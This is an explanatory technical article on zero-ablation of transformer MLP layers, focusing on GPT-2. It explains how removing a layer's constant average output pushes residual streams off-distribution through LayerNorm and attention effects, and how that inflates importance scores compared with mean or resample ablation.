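# Zero-ablating transformer MLP layers: off-distribution effects and the case of GPT-2's first MLP

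## The residual stream, MLP layers and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute and how they feed into one another to produce its output. In ablation, one of the field's standard tools, a researcher runs a trained model on some text, replaces the output of one part during the run, and checks how much worse the prediction becomes. A large drop in prediction quality counts as evidence that the part mattered. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. For MLP layers, one of the two kinds of layer in a transformer language model, the result of this zero-ablation is hard to interpret, and GPT-2's first MLP layer is the hardest case.

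Much of the evidence on this question comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and it is tiny by 2026 standards.

### Inside a GPT-2 block

GPT-2 cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At each position, it produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The model has 12 blocks between input and output, each with an attention layer of 12 heads followed by an MLP layer.

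What connects the layers is the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token (its embedding) and one for the position. Every layer then reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. For block $\ell$, counting from 0 to 11, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, write the two updates as

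$$a_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}_{1,\ell}(x_\ell))$$

$$x_{\ell+1} = a_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}_{2,\ell}(a_\ell))$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream entering the block, $a_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output, and LN is LayerNorm, a rescaling step explained below. Because attention comes before the MLP in each block, the first MLP layer, MLP0, receives the embedding plus the first attention layer's output. Only attention layers move information between token positions, and in GPT-2 they move it only from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so any information MLP0 receives about neighbouring tokens has come through that first attention layer.

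After twelve rounds of the two updates, the final stream $x_{12}$ is a sum of 25 terms: the starting vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive form as central because it lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from single components. Ablation is less clean than the sum suggests, because zeroing an MLP layer removes its term and also changes every later term, since the model computes those from a stream that contained the removed one.

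After the last block, GPT-2 applies one more LayerNorm and multiplies the result by the transpose of the token-embedding matrix to get the logits. In OpenAI's code, a copy of which is on DagsHub, the input embedding and the output step share this matrix, so the vector that represents "Mary" in the input is also the direction that raises the logit for "Mary" in the output. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, dislikes this arrangement because it imposes a symmetry that language doesn't have. For example, "The" often follows a full stop, but a full stop rarely follows "The".

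LayerNorm acts on a copy of the stream each time a layer reads it, and leaves the stream itself alone. In the released code it is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the 768 entries at that position, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant ($10^{-5}$) that prevents division by zero, and $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors that scale and shift each entry ($\odot$ means entry by entry). Double every number in the stream and the layer receives practically the same input as before. So the absolute size of a term in the stream hardly matters to the layers that read it. Its size relative to everything else does.

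Ablating one component of the stream also changes how LayerNorm rescales the rest. If the stream is the sum of two vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other and each with mean zero, removing one reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The other vector is then about 41% larger after LayerNorm than before, even though the ablation didn't change it directly. Barez and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their equations, as many papers do, because for a fixed input it amounts to a linear map and a single rescaling factor. That is reasonable for describing an ordinary run, but an ablation changes the input and therefore the rescaling factor.

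The MLP layer itself is short:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \mathrm{GELU}(zW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The input $z$ is the normalised copy of the stream. The matrix $W_1$ expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072, one for each neuron of the layer, and $b_1$ shifts each of them. GELU then acts on each neuron separately, with $\mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$. Large positive values pass through almost unchanged, and large negative values come out close to zero. $W_2$ maps the result back to 768 numbers, and the layer then adds a second bias, $b_2$. This bias is the same vector at every position of every input, and the layer would add it to the stream even if every neuron output zero.

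### The indirect object task

Several of the ablation experiments use the same small test, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the sensible next word is "John", which can be found by choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates of this kind and filled them with random names, places and objects, each one token long, so that prompts from the same template line up position by position.

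Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is also a difference in log-probability, so a gap of 3.56 makes "John" about 35 times as probable as "Mary". The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many words besides the two names can follow "gave the apple to".

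Nanda recommends the logit difference because it isolates the choice between the two names from the rest of the prediction, such as whether a name should come next at all. However, if an ablation lowers both names' logits by the same amount, the logit difference does not change, even though the model may now predict something absurd.

### Kinds of ablation

The usual importance score is a gap in performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as

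$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

where $M$ is the model, $A$ the component, $M^{\setminus A}$ the model with that component ablated, and $P$ the average loss over a chosen set of prompts. With the ordinary training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, an ablation that halves the probability of "John" on our prompt adds 0.69 to the loss. Li and Janson instead compare the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model. This counts any departure from normal behaviour as damage, including a lucky improvement.

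The formula doesn't specify what replaces the component's output. Five replacements are common, described here for an MLP layer and the prompt about Mary, John and the apple.

- Zero ablation writes in the zero vector. The layer adds nothing to the stream, not even $b_2$.
- Mean ablation writes in the layer's average output over a reference set of prompts. If that set consists of prompts from the same template with different names, the average at the second "Mary" still carries the information that a name stands there, but no longer which name.
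- Resample ablation writes in the output that the layer gives on another prompt, drawn at random, such as "After Peter and Laura went to the office, Peter gave a ring to".
- Counterfactual ablation also borrows from another prompt, but from one matched to the original in everything except the detail the task depends on: "When Alice and Kevin went to the store, Sarah gave the apple to". The store, the apple and the grammar survive, and the repeated name does not.
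- Optimal ablation writes in whichever fixed vector does the least damage on average over the task's prompts. Li and Janson find it by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

Papers use these terms loosely, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls resampling "interchange ablation", while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines resample ablation as swapping in an activation from a counterfactual input, which merges the third and fourth items above. The latter paper uses zero ablation for its main experiments, though it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Zero is an especially unusual value for an MLP output, and the choice of replacement can change the score a great deal.

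Mean ablation also requires choosing a reference set, the prompts over which activations are averaged. Wang and colleagues used versions of their task's prompts with three unrelated names. In the ordinary prompts one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those would have preserved the fact that a name is duplicated, which is part of what the model needs to answer correctly. They averaged within each template separately so that activations at verbs were not averaged with activations at nouns.

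### The other choices

The replacement value is one of several settings in an ablation, though it gets most of the attention. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave such choices implicit.

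The results of an ablation can depend on exactly where the activation is overwritten. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed single attention heads in two ways, once before the layer mixes its heads together and once, wrongly, after. On a copying task, the two sets of scores were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the five most important heads under each method were entirely different. MLP layers have a milder version of this problem. Setting all 3,072 neurons to zero leaves the output bias $b_2$ in the stream, while setting the layer's output to zero removes $b_2$ as well. Both could be called "zeroing the MLP", but only the second is zero ablation of the layer.

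A researcher also has to choose which token positions to ablate. The prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and an MLP layer produces a separate output at each. The researcher can overwrite all 14 outputs or just one, such as the output at the second "Mary". Information in GPT-2 moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so overwriting one output disturbs only that position and those after it. Overwriting all of them disrupts the model much more, because attention heads in later layers then receive altered vectors from every position, so scores from the two designs are not comparable.

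Accuracy, meaning how often the right name gets a higher logit than the wrong one, is a poor measure here because an ablation that halved the logit difference on every prompt would leave accuracy unchanged at 99.3%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* calls for matched controls and a continuous measure that is not at its ceiling or floor. Loss and logit difference are both continuous, but they can disagree because loss rises when the model becomes less likely to predict a name at all, while logit difference may not change.

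The last choice is whether the later layers may react. Write $m$ for the layer's normal output and $r$ for its replacement. If the researcher overwrites $m$ and lets everything downstream run as usual, the change in the prediction is the total effect of the ablation. It includes the swap of $m$ for $r$ in the final stream and also every change in what the later layers add. If the researcher instead holds all later layers to the outputs they gave on the intact run, the final stream becomes exactly

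$$x_{12} - m + r$$

and the resulting change in the prediction is the direct effect. An unqualified "ablation" in a paper nearly always means the total effect.

Some intermediate methods send a component's altered output to only part of the model. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends it only along chosen routes. To measure a direct effect on the logits, they froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLP layers and LayerNorm, so their "direct" effect includes some reaction from later MLPs. Edge ablation, which Miller and colleagues describe, is narrower. One chosen later component receives the altered output, and all the others receive the original.

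A component's total effect can differ greatly from its direct effect. Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads late in GPT-2 small that are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the end of the prompt. By direct effect, these were among the most important heads in the model. Yet ablating all three and letting the rest of the model respond reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads changed their output and compensated for the loss. Later layers can also add to the damage from an ablation, and MLP0 has 22 layers after it.

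## How setting an MLP's output to zero takes the model off-distribution

During training, the layers after an MLP always receive a residual stream that includes its output. Setting that output to zero may give those layers a vector unlike any they received in training. The size of the difference depends heavily on the MLP's average output, the part that is the same on every prompt. This part is easy to overlook because a constant carries no information about the text.

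### What off-distribution means for a residual stream

Suppose a researcher runs the intact model on a large sample of its training text and records the residual stream just after one MLP layer, at every token position. The recorded vectors form a cloud in 768-dimensional space. A stream vector is off-distribution at that layer if it lies outside the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the cloud. The 99.9% threshold is a convention, so it is usually more useful to ask how far off-distribution a vector is than whether it is off-distribution at all.

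A vector can be off-distribution even when each of its parts is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows this with natural vectors that fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. The vectors $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge of the disc. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41% further than the edge. The paper proves that some splice of this kind falls outside the distribution unless the natural vectors fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

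Resample ablation can also take the model off-distribution. It adds an MLP's output from one prompt to the residual stream of another, and the sum may be unlike the streams the model normally produces, even though the model itself produced the MLP output.

### Measuring the distance

Here $x$ is the normal stream just after the MLP layer, and $m$ is the layer's output. Zero ablation replaces $x$ with $a = x - m$. There are several ways to measure the size of this change.

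- The length ratio $\lVert a\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$ shows how much the stream has shrunk or grown.
- The relative change $\lVert m\rVert / \lVert a\rVert$ compares the MLP's output with the stream it was added to. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) uses this measure on a small transformer trained on a synthetic task, and finds that the first MLP changes the stream little at the position examined.
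- The cosine between $a$ and $x$ shows how far the stream has turned. It is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the two are at right angles.
- The Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by how much natural streams vary along it:

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the natural streams at that layer. This last measure can detect a change that the others miss. If natural streams have a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction, moving 3 units along it is a shift of 30 standard deviations, but it hardly affects the length or the cosine of a stream of length 200.

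*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a replaced activation as off-distribution when its Mahalanobis distance $D$ exceeds 2. That cut-off would be reasonable for a single number, but if natural streams followed a 768-dimensional normal distribution, an ordinary one would have a $D$ of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, and the formula as written would flag practically all of them. It is safer to compute $D$ for natural streams not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and compare the ablated streams with those.

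Other measures don't assume a particular shape for the cloud. One is the distance to the nearest natural vector. Another is the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one cloud into another. Grant and colleagues used it to test three common interventions, not including zero ablation, and found that all three moved the stream further than samples of natural streams ordinarily differ from each other.

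An activation can be far from the model's usual activations without affecting the output much. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation. GPT-2 has one such direction by design. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the input to any layer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance predicts one kind of harm. They planted hidden units in GPT-2 small and three larger models. The units are inactive on all of the test prompts and activate only when an intervention pushes a later MLP's input past its normal range. Liu and Chen switched the units off to find which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of the units. They then scored how well distance identified those interventions, on a scale where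 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across the four models, which is worse than chance, because misleading interventions tended to lie closer to natural streams than sound ones did. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.60 to 0.73 in GPT-2 small but as low as 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. These interventions swapped or steered activations rather than zeroing them, and the hidden units were artificial. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons being outside their normal range. Still, the result is a good reason to treat distance as a sign that later layers are receiving unfamiliar inputs, and to measure the damage separately.

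### The average and the variation

An MLP's output at a given position splits into two parts:

$$m = \bar m + v$$

The vector $\bar m$ is the layer's average output over a reference set of text, and $v$ is whatever this particular prompt adds to or subtracts from that average. Because $v$ averages to zero, the squared lengths split in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert m\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

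Mean ablation removes $v$ and keeps $\bar m$, while zero ablation removes both. The two ablated streams therefore differ by $\bar m$, the same vector on every prompt. All the information about the prompt is in $v$, so both methods remove the same information.

The mean output $\bar m$ is probably sizeable in GPT-2. It is the output bias $b_2$ plus the average activations of the 3,072 neurons multiplied by $W_2$. A GELU neuron can't output less than about −0.17 but has no upper limit, so its average is seldom exactly zero. The neurons' contributions could cancel out, but nothing in the architecture makes them.

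There appears to be no published layer-by-layer table of the size of GPT-2 small's MLP outputs and of their averages, $\bar m$. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the typical length of an MLP output grows from about 10 in the early blocks to about 100 in the late ones, while the length of the stream grows from about 30 to over 200. MLP outputs are therefore a substantial part of the stream, but these figures do not separate the average output from the variation around it. To find out how far zero ablation moves GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to measure $\bar m$ directly, which takes one pass over a sample of text.

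The extreme case is a component whose output never changes. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, describe an argument from Nanda about an attention head that always adds 100 to the stream. Zeroing this head may badly damage the model, even though the head's output doesn't depend on the input, because later layers have learned to work with that 100 in place. Zero ablation would then give the head a high importance score, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the head computes something about the text.

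Bhargav and Gu apply the argument to a three-layer transformer they trained to continue number sequences. They mean-ablated the attention heads in the middle layer, using averages over 1,000 samples, and the mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They call this very close to the original and conclude that the heads' outputs depend little on the input. The increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it doubles the error. The experiment measures the effect of removing $v$, but not the effect of removing $\bar m$.

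*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a way to cut models down to the components that a task needs. The researchers reasoned that zeroing an irrelevant component could still send later, relevant ones off-distribution. When they tried zero ablation, they had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

### From the zeroed output to the later layers

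Consider a stream with only two numbers. Everything except the MLP contributes $(1, 0)$, and the MLP writes $(0, 3)$ on every prompt. Its average is $(0, 3)$ and its variation is zero, so it carries no information. For simplicity, let the normalisation step scale each vector to length 1 without subtracting the mean first. (With only two entries, full LayerNorm would turn almost every vector into $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$.)

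The normal stream is $(1, 3)$, which has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. After normalisation, a later layer reads $(0.32, 0.95)$. When the researcher zeroes the MLP, the stream becomes $(1, 0)$, and the later layer reads $(1, 0)$. This removes the second coordinate, as expected, but it also roughly triples the first, which the researcher never touched. Mean ablation writes $(0, 3)$ back in, so nothing changes.

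By the measures above, the length ratio and the cosine are both 0.32, and the relative change is 3. The Mahalanobis distance is infinite because the second coordinate never varies in normal runs. All four indicate a large displacement, even though no information is lost.

The example becomes more realistic if the MLP writes $(0.2, 3)$ for half of the prompts and $(-0.2, 3)$ for the rest. The average is still $(0, 3)$, but the output now varies by $(\pm 0.2, 0)$, the only part that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only this variation, while zero ablation also removes the 3. The average accounts for 9 of the 9.04 units of the output's squared length, so nearly all of the displacement under zero ablation comes from the part that is the same for every prompt.

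An MLP neuron in a later layer might multiply the first coordinate by 10, subtract 5 and apply GELU. On a normal run, its input is about −1.8 and its output is close to zero. After the ablation, its input and output are both about 5, so a neuron that was almost inactive on every normal prompt now writes a large vector into the residual stream.

Attention can change even more sharply, because a head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a vector from one by a vector from the other. Suppose a head's score is 5 times the product of the two first coordinates. Zeroing the MLP at both positions then raises the score from 0.5 to 5. The softmax exponentiates the score, so the position's weight relative to one that scores 0 rises from about 1.6 to about 148. A head that used to spread its attention across positions now copies almost entirely from one.

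The change in length also has an effect that builds up over later layers. These layers receive normalised inputs, so they may keep adding vectors of roughly the usual size to a stream that is now much shorter. In the example, a later output of length 0.5 used to be 16% as long as the stream and is now 50% as long. Each layer's output then has more influence on the stream's direction than it did in training, and that direction drifts further from normal with each block. Even a pure change of length can therefore do harm in a deep model, although the next LayerNorm cancels it out.

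Removing an MLP doesn't always shorten the stream. It does so when

$$2\,a\cdot m + \lVert m\rVert^2 > 0$$

This holds unless the MLP's output points strongly against the rest of the residual stream. Removing an MLP that mostly cancels what earlier layers wrote would make the residual stream vector longer, and LayerNorm would then shrink the other contributions.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the rescaling in a real model, for attention heads rather than MLPs. They ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, over a million tokens of text. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most directly to the right answer. On those tokens, the final LayerNorm amplified the rest of the stream 100% of the time under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. They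 give the resulting change in the correct token's logit as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are LayerNorm's scaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a correct token with a logit of 15 and a head that contributes 0.2 to it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.20. The correct token's logit rises by about 0.1, even though the researcher has removed a component that was helping. Rushing and Nanda observed this reversal with zero ablation of another head in the same layer, where only the LayerNorm could have caused it.

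The effect is also large in GPT-2 small. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the output of one of the model's 144 attention heads at a time from the final residual stream, with all the other layers frozen. They compared the true change in the correct token's logit with an estimate that holds LayerNorm's scale fixed. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm's rescaling, the difference was zero. An MLP layer's output usually has a larger norm than a single head's, so removing it should change the scale more.

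Mean ablation can also take the model off-distribution. Averaging cancels out variation, so $\bar m$ is shorter than a typical $m$, and inserting it usually shortens the stream too. This fits the figure of 98.75% in Pythia. *Beyond Importance* (2026) describes mean ablation as a way to "remove without distributional shock", which is true of the two-number example, where the output never varies, but not in general. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to insert if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and damage is measured as squared error. GPT-2's later layers don't respond linearly, because they contain LayerNorm, softmax and GELU, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice.

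### The first token position

The first position in a prompt behaves differently from the others. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to copy must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Baroni and colleagues found that in an unmodified GPT-2 model, 55.3% of heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention.

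The residual stream at the first position also has an unusually large norm. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that this norm jumps from about 500 to about 3,600 in layer 3, which they traced to that layer's attention, and that it is typically close to ten times the norm at other positions. In a model where an early MLP writes the large values instead, zeroing that MLP at the first position would remove them. At every later position in the prompt, heads that relied on the first position as a default place to put their attention would then attend to tokens they normally ignore. Zeroing an MLP before the jump in GPT-2 Medium could have a similar effect indirectly, by changing the input to layer 3's attention.

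Li and Janson avoid the problem by not ablating the first position. They put the same padding token in front of every prompt and zero the component from the next position onwards. The stream at the padding token is identical for every prompt because nothing comes before it, so it contains no information about Mary or John. They treat this position as part of the architecture. The 14-token prompt about the apple would have 15 positions, and they would zero the component at the last 14.

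This works only with the padding token. Without it, the first position holds a word of the prompt, such as "When". Leaving that position untouched would then preserve some information about the text, while zeroing it would disturb the attention sink.

The first position can also distort the measures of distance. If its vector is ten times as long as each of the other 14, it accounts for 100 of the 114 units of squared length in the prompt, or 88%. A covariance matrix estimated from all 15 positions would mostly describe the gap between the first token and the rest, and a badly displaced vector elsewhere could look normal. The first position should therefore be left out of averages and covariances or treated separately. Baroni and colleagues similarly excluded the first token and the end-of-text marker when they chose a target scale for their modified models.

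Length only partly explains attention sinks. In the version without LayerNorm, the first token's vector had a length between about 300 and 500 in every layer, but 45.3% of heads still used that token as a sink. So a replacement vector of the right length may not be enough to keep those heads working normally.

### When zero is a familiar value

For some components, zero is close to the average or is a value they often take. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, studied the individual numbers that attention heads compute before their final matrix. Most of these "attention neurons" have roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, so replacing them with zero or with the mean does almost the same thing. The researchers replaced a random half of them in several models. Two of the models gave these losses:

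| Replacement for half of the attention neurons | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Most common value | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Values from a run on generated text | 4.26 | 5.88 |

The results for zero and mean ablation differ by 0.10 or less. The values in the last row did far more damage, although they came from actual runs of the model. Those runs were on a different text, so the values did not fit the rest of the stream, which is the splicing problem again. Pochinkov and colleagues left out MLP neurons because those neurons' activation function favours positive values. Their result therefore can't justify zeroing an MLP, where the average is likely to be further from zero.

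Whole attention heads can show the same pattern. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with their means. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure.

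*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) also found that zero and the mean gave similar results, but it replaced weights in Gemma-3-1B, not activations. A weight matrix's overall mean is tiny compared with its individual weights, so filling an MLP's whole output matrix with that mean makes the layer's output almost zero. Both replacements remove the layer's average output $\bar m$, so we can't tell from their similar results whether losing $\bar m$ matters.

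An older result seems to contradict the case against zero-ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of feature maps (each one detector's output across the whole picture) in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Setting the feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means.

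The likely reason is that these networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A detector that outputs 0 on 90% of pictures and 5 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Zero is its normal output when the feature is absent, so replacing its output with the mean gives later layers an unfamiliar input. This result fits the definition, which depends on whether the network has received the value before, so neither zero nor the mean is safe in every network.

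The same reasoning applies to a single neuron inside a GPT-2 MLP, since GELU outputs are close to zero for strongly negative inputs. It doesn't extend to the whole layer, because each of the 3,072 neurons may often be near zero without all of them being near zero on the same token. Even if they were, the layer would still output the bias $b_2$.

Zero ablation can also keep a model on-distribution if its training skipped whole layers at random. A skipped MLP adds nothing to the residual stream, just like a zero-ablated one, so the model learns to predict without it. For such a model, mean ablation could easily be further off-distribution than zero ablation, and the damage from zeroing would mostly reflect the loss of what the layer computed.

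This protection depends on which parts of the model training skipped and how many it skipped at once. If training always dropped attention and MLP together, the later layers never received a stream that lacked only the MLP's output. With 12 MLPs and a 10% chance of skipping each one independently, six or more would be missing in only about 0.05% of training passes, so zeroing six at once would still produce inputs that were rare in training.

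Morcos and colleagues found a limit of this kind with dropout, which zeroes random neurons, rather than whole layers, during training. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost little training accuracy while the share of ablated neurons was below the rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy quickly, while those trained on the correct labels lost less. GPT-2's training did not skip layers, so its later layers were not trained to work without an MLP's output.

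## Why zero ablation raises the importance score

Zeroing an MLP removes both its average output $\bar m$ and the informative variation $v$. Losing $\bar m$ can do a lot of damage, and that damage raises the zero-ablation importance score.

### The argument and the main objection

The case against zero ablation rests on three premises.

1. A component's importance on a task is how much worse the model predicts without the information that the component supplies about the particular prompt.
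2. Zeroing an MLP removes that information, and it also removes a constant.
3. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any harm from its absence is not importance in this sense.

A zero-ablation score therefore combines importance with the model's reaction to losing the constant. This alone doesn't show that the score is too high, because that reaction could offset some of the harm from losing the information. Li and Janson give a short proof, shown below, that the score is too high.

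Wang and colleagues made this argument briefly in 2022. They called zero an arbitrary value and pointed out that later parts of the model might rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results, so they used mean ablation.

One objection to the first premise is that GPT-2 also depends on the constant. Its later layers learned to work with $\bar m$ in place, so if removing it ruins the predictions, an importance score could reasonably include that effect. Some researchers choose zero ablation for this reason. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it to find out what happens when a group of attention heads stops working altogether, and treats a high score only as evidence that the model depends on the group in that sense.

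The best reply is that the constant doesn't have to belong to the MLP at all. For any fixed vector $c$,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \big[\mathrm{MLP}(z) - c\big] + c$$

A programmer could subtract $c$ from the MLP's output bias $b_2$ and add a separate bias $c$ to the residual stream just after the layer. The new model would give the same output as the old one on every prompt. But if $c = \bar m$, zeroing the new MLP leaves $\bar m$ in the stream, which is what mean ablation does in the old model, so the two models get different zero-ablation scores.

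The gap can equal the whole score. An MLP that writes the same vector on every prompt may get a high zero score, as in the earlier example where removing such a vector tripled another number after normalisation. If the programmer moves that vector into a separate bias, the MLP writes zeros, and zeroing it changes nothing. By choosing which vector $c$ to move, the programmer can make the zero score equal the score for any constant replacement, good or bad.

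None of the other four replacements has this problem. Mean ablation, for instance, inserts the new MLP's average output, $\bar m - c$, and the separate bias adds $c$ back, so the stream is the same as under mean ablation of the old model. The constant $c$ cancels in the same way under resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves a related result for single neurons. If a neuron always outputs the constant $c$, we can add its contribution to the next layer's bias and remove the neuron without changing the network's output. The paper also argues that a method for choosing which neurons to keep should select the same ones in any two networks that compute the same function. It tests this on networks with ReLU neurons, where multiplying a neuron's output by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's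 function unchanged.

A popular pruning method, which keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most, failed the test. After random rescalings by factors between 0.01 and 100, the sets of neurons it kept had an average overlap of 0.35, where 1 means identical sets and chance gives about 0.33. A score that also takes the outgoing weights into account kept the same neurons every time. Zero ablation of a neuron would pass this test, because rescaling zero still gives zero, but it can't handle shifts, such as moving a bias out of an MLP.

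OpenAI trained GPT-2 with $b_2$ inside the MLP, so the constant is part of the layer as it exists, and zero ablation is the right test for finding out what happens when this block of code returns zeros. But the result depends partly on where the programmers put a bias. Zero ablation is also the wrong test for an engineer who wants to delete the layer to save computing time. The engineer would keep the constant, because adding it takes 768 additions at each token position, while the MLP takes about 4.7 million multiplications.

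### The linear case

How much the constant adds to the score is easiest to see when the rest of the model responds linearly. Suppose we measure a single number $y$, such as the difference between the logits for "he" and "she", and the MLP affects it only through a fixed direction $w$:

$$y = w\cdot m + \text{terms that the ablation does not change}$$

Write $s = w\cdot m$ for the MLP's contribution on a given prompt. Across prompts, $s$ has an average $\bar s = w\cdot\bar m$ and a variance $V$. The constant part of the MLP's output determines $\bar s$, and the varying part determines $V$. If the importance score is the expected squared change in $y$, then the three standard replacements give

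$$\text{zero:}\quad \mathbb{E}[(0-s)^2] = V + \bar s^2$$

$$\text{mean:}\quad \mathbb{E}[(\bar s-s)^2] = V$$

$$\text{resample:}\quad \mathbb{E}[(s'-s)^2] = 2V$$

In the last line, $s'$ is the contribution on another, independently drawn prompt. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one, because their variances add. The constant $\bar s$ appears only in the zero score.

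| MLP's contribution to $y$ | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\bar s = 3$, $V = 1$ | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| $\bar s = 0.5$, $V = 1$ | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |

Both MLPs vary equally across prompts, so they have the same mean-ablation and resample-ablation scores. But the zero-ablation score is eight times as high for the MLP with an average contribution of 3 as for the one with an average of 0.5, and nine tenths of the higher score comes from the constant average. When the average is 0.5, zero ablation gives a lower score than resampling. It gives a higher score only when $\bar s^2 > V$, that is, when the average contribution is more than one standard deviation from zero.

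The constant can also reverse a ranking. An MLP with $\bar s = 0.5$ and $V = 4$ has a zero score of 4.25, less than half the 10 in the table, even though its contribution has four times the variance.

Replacing the MLP's contribution with any constant $k$ gives a score of $V + (k-\bar s)^2$. So in the linear case, the mean gives the lowest score of any constant, and zero ablation scores $\bar s^2$ higher than mean ablation. When the averages are close to zero, the two methods should give similar scores.

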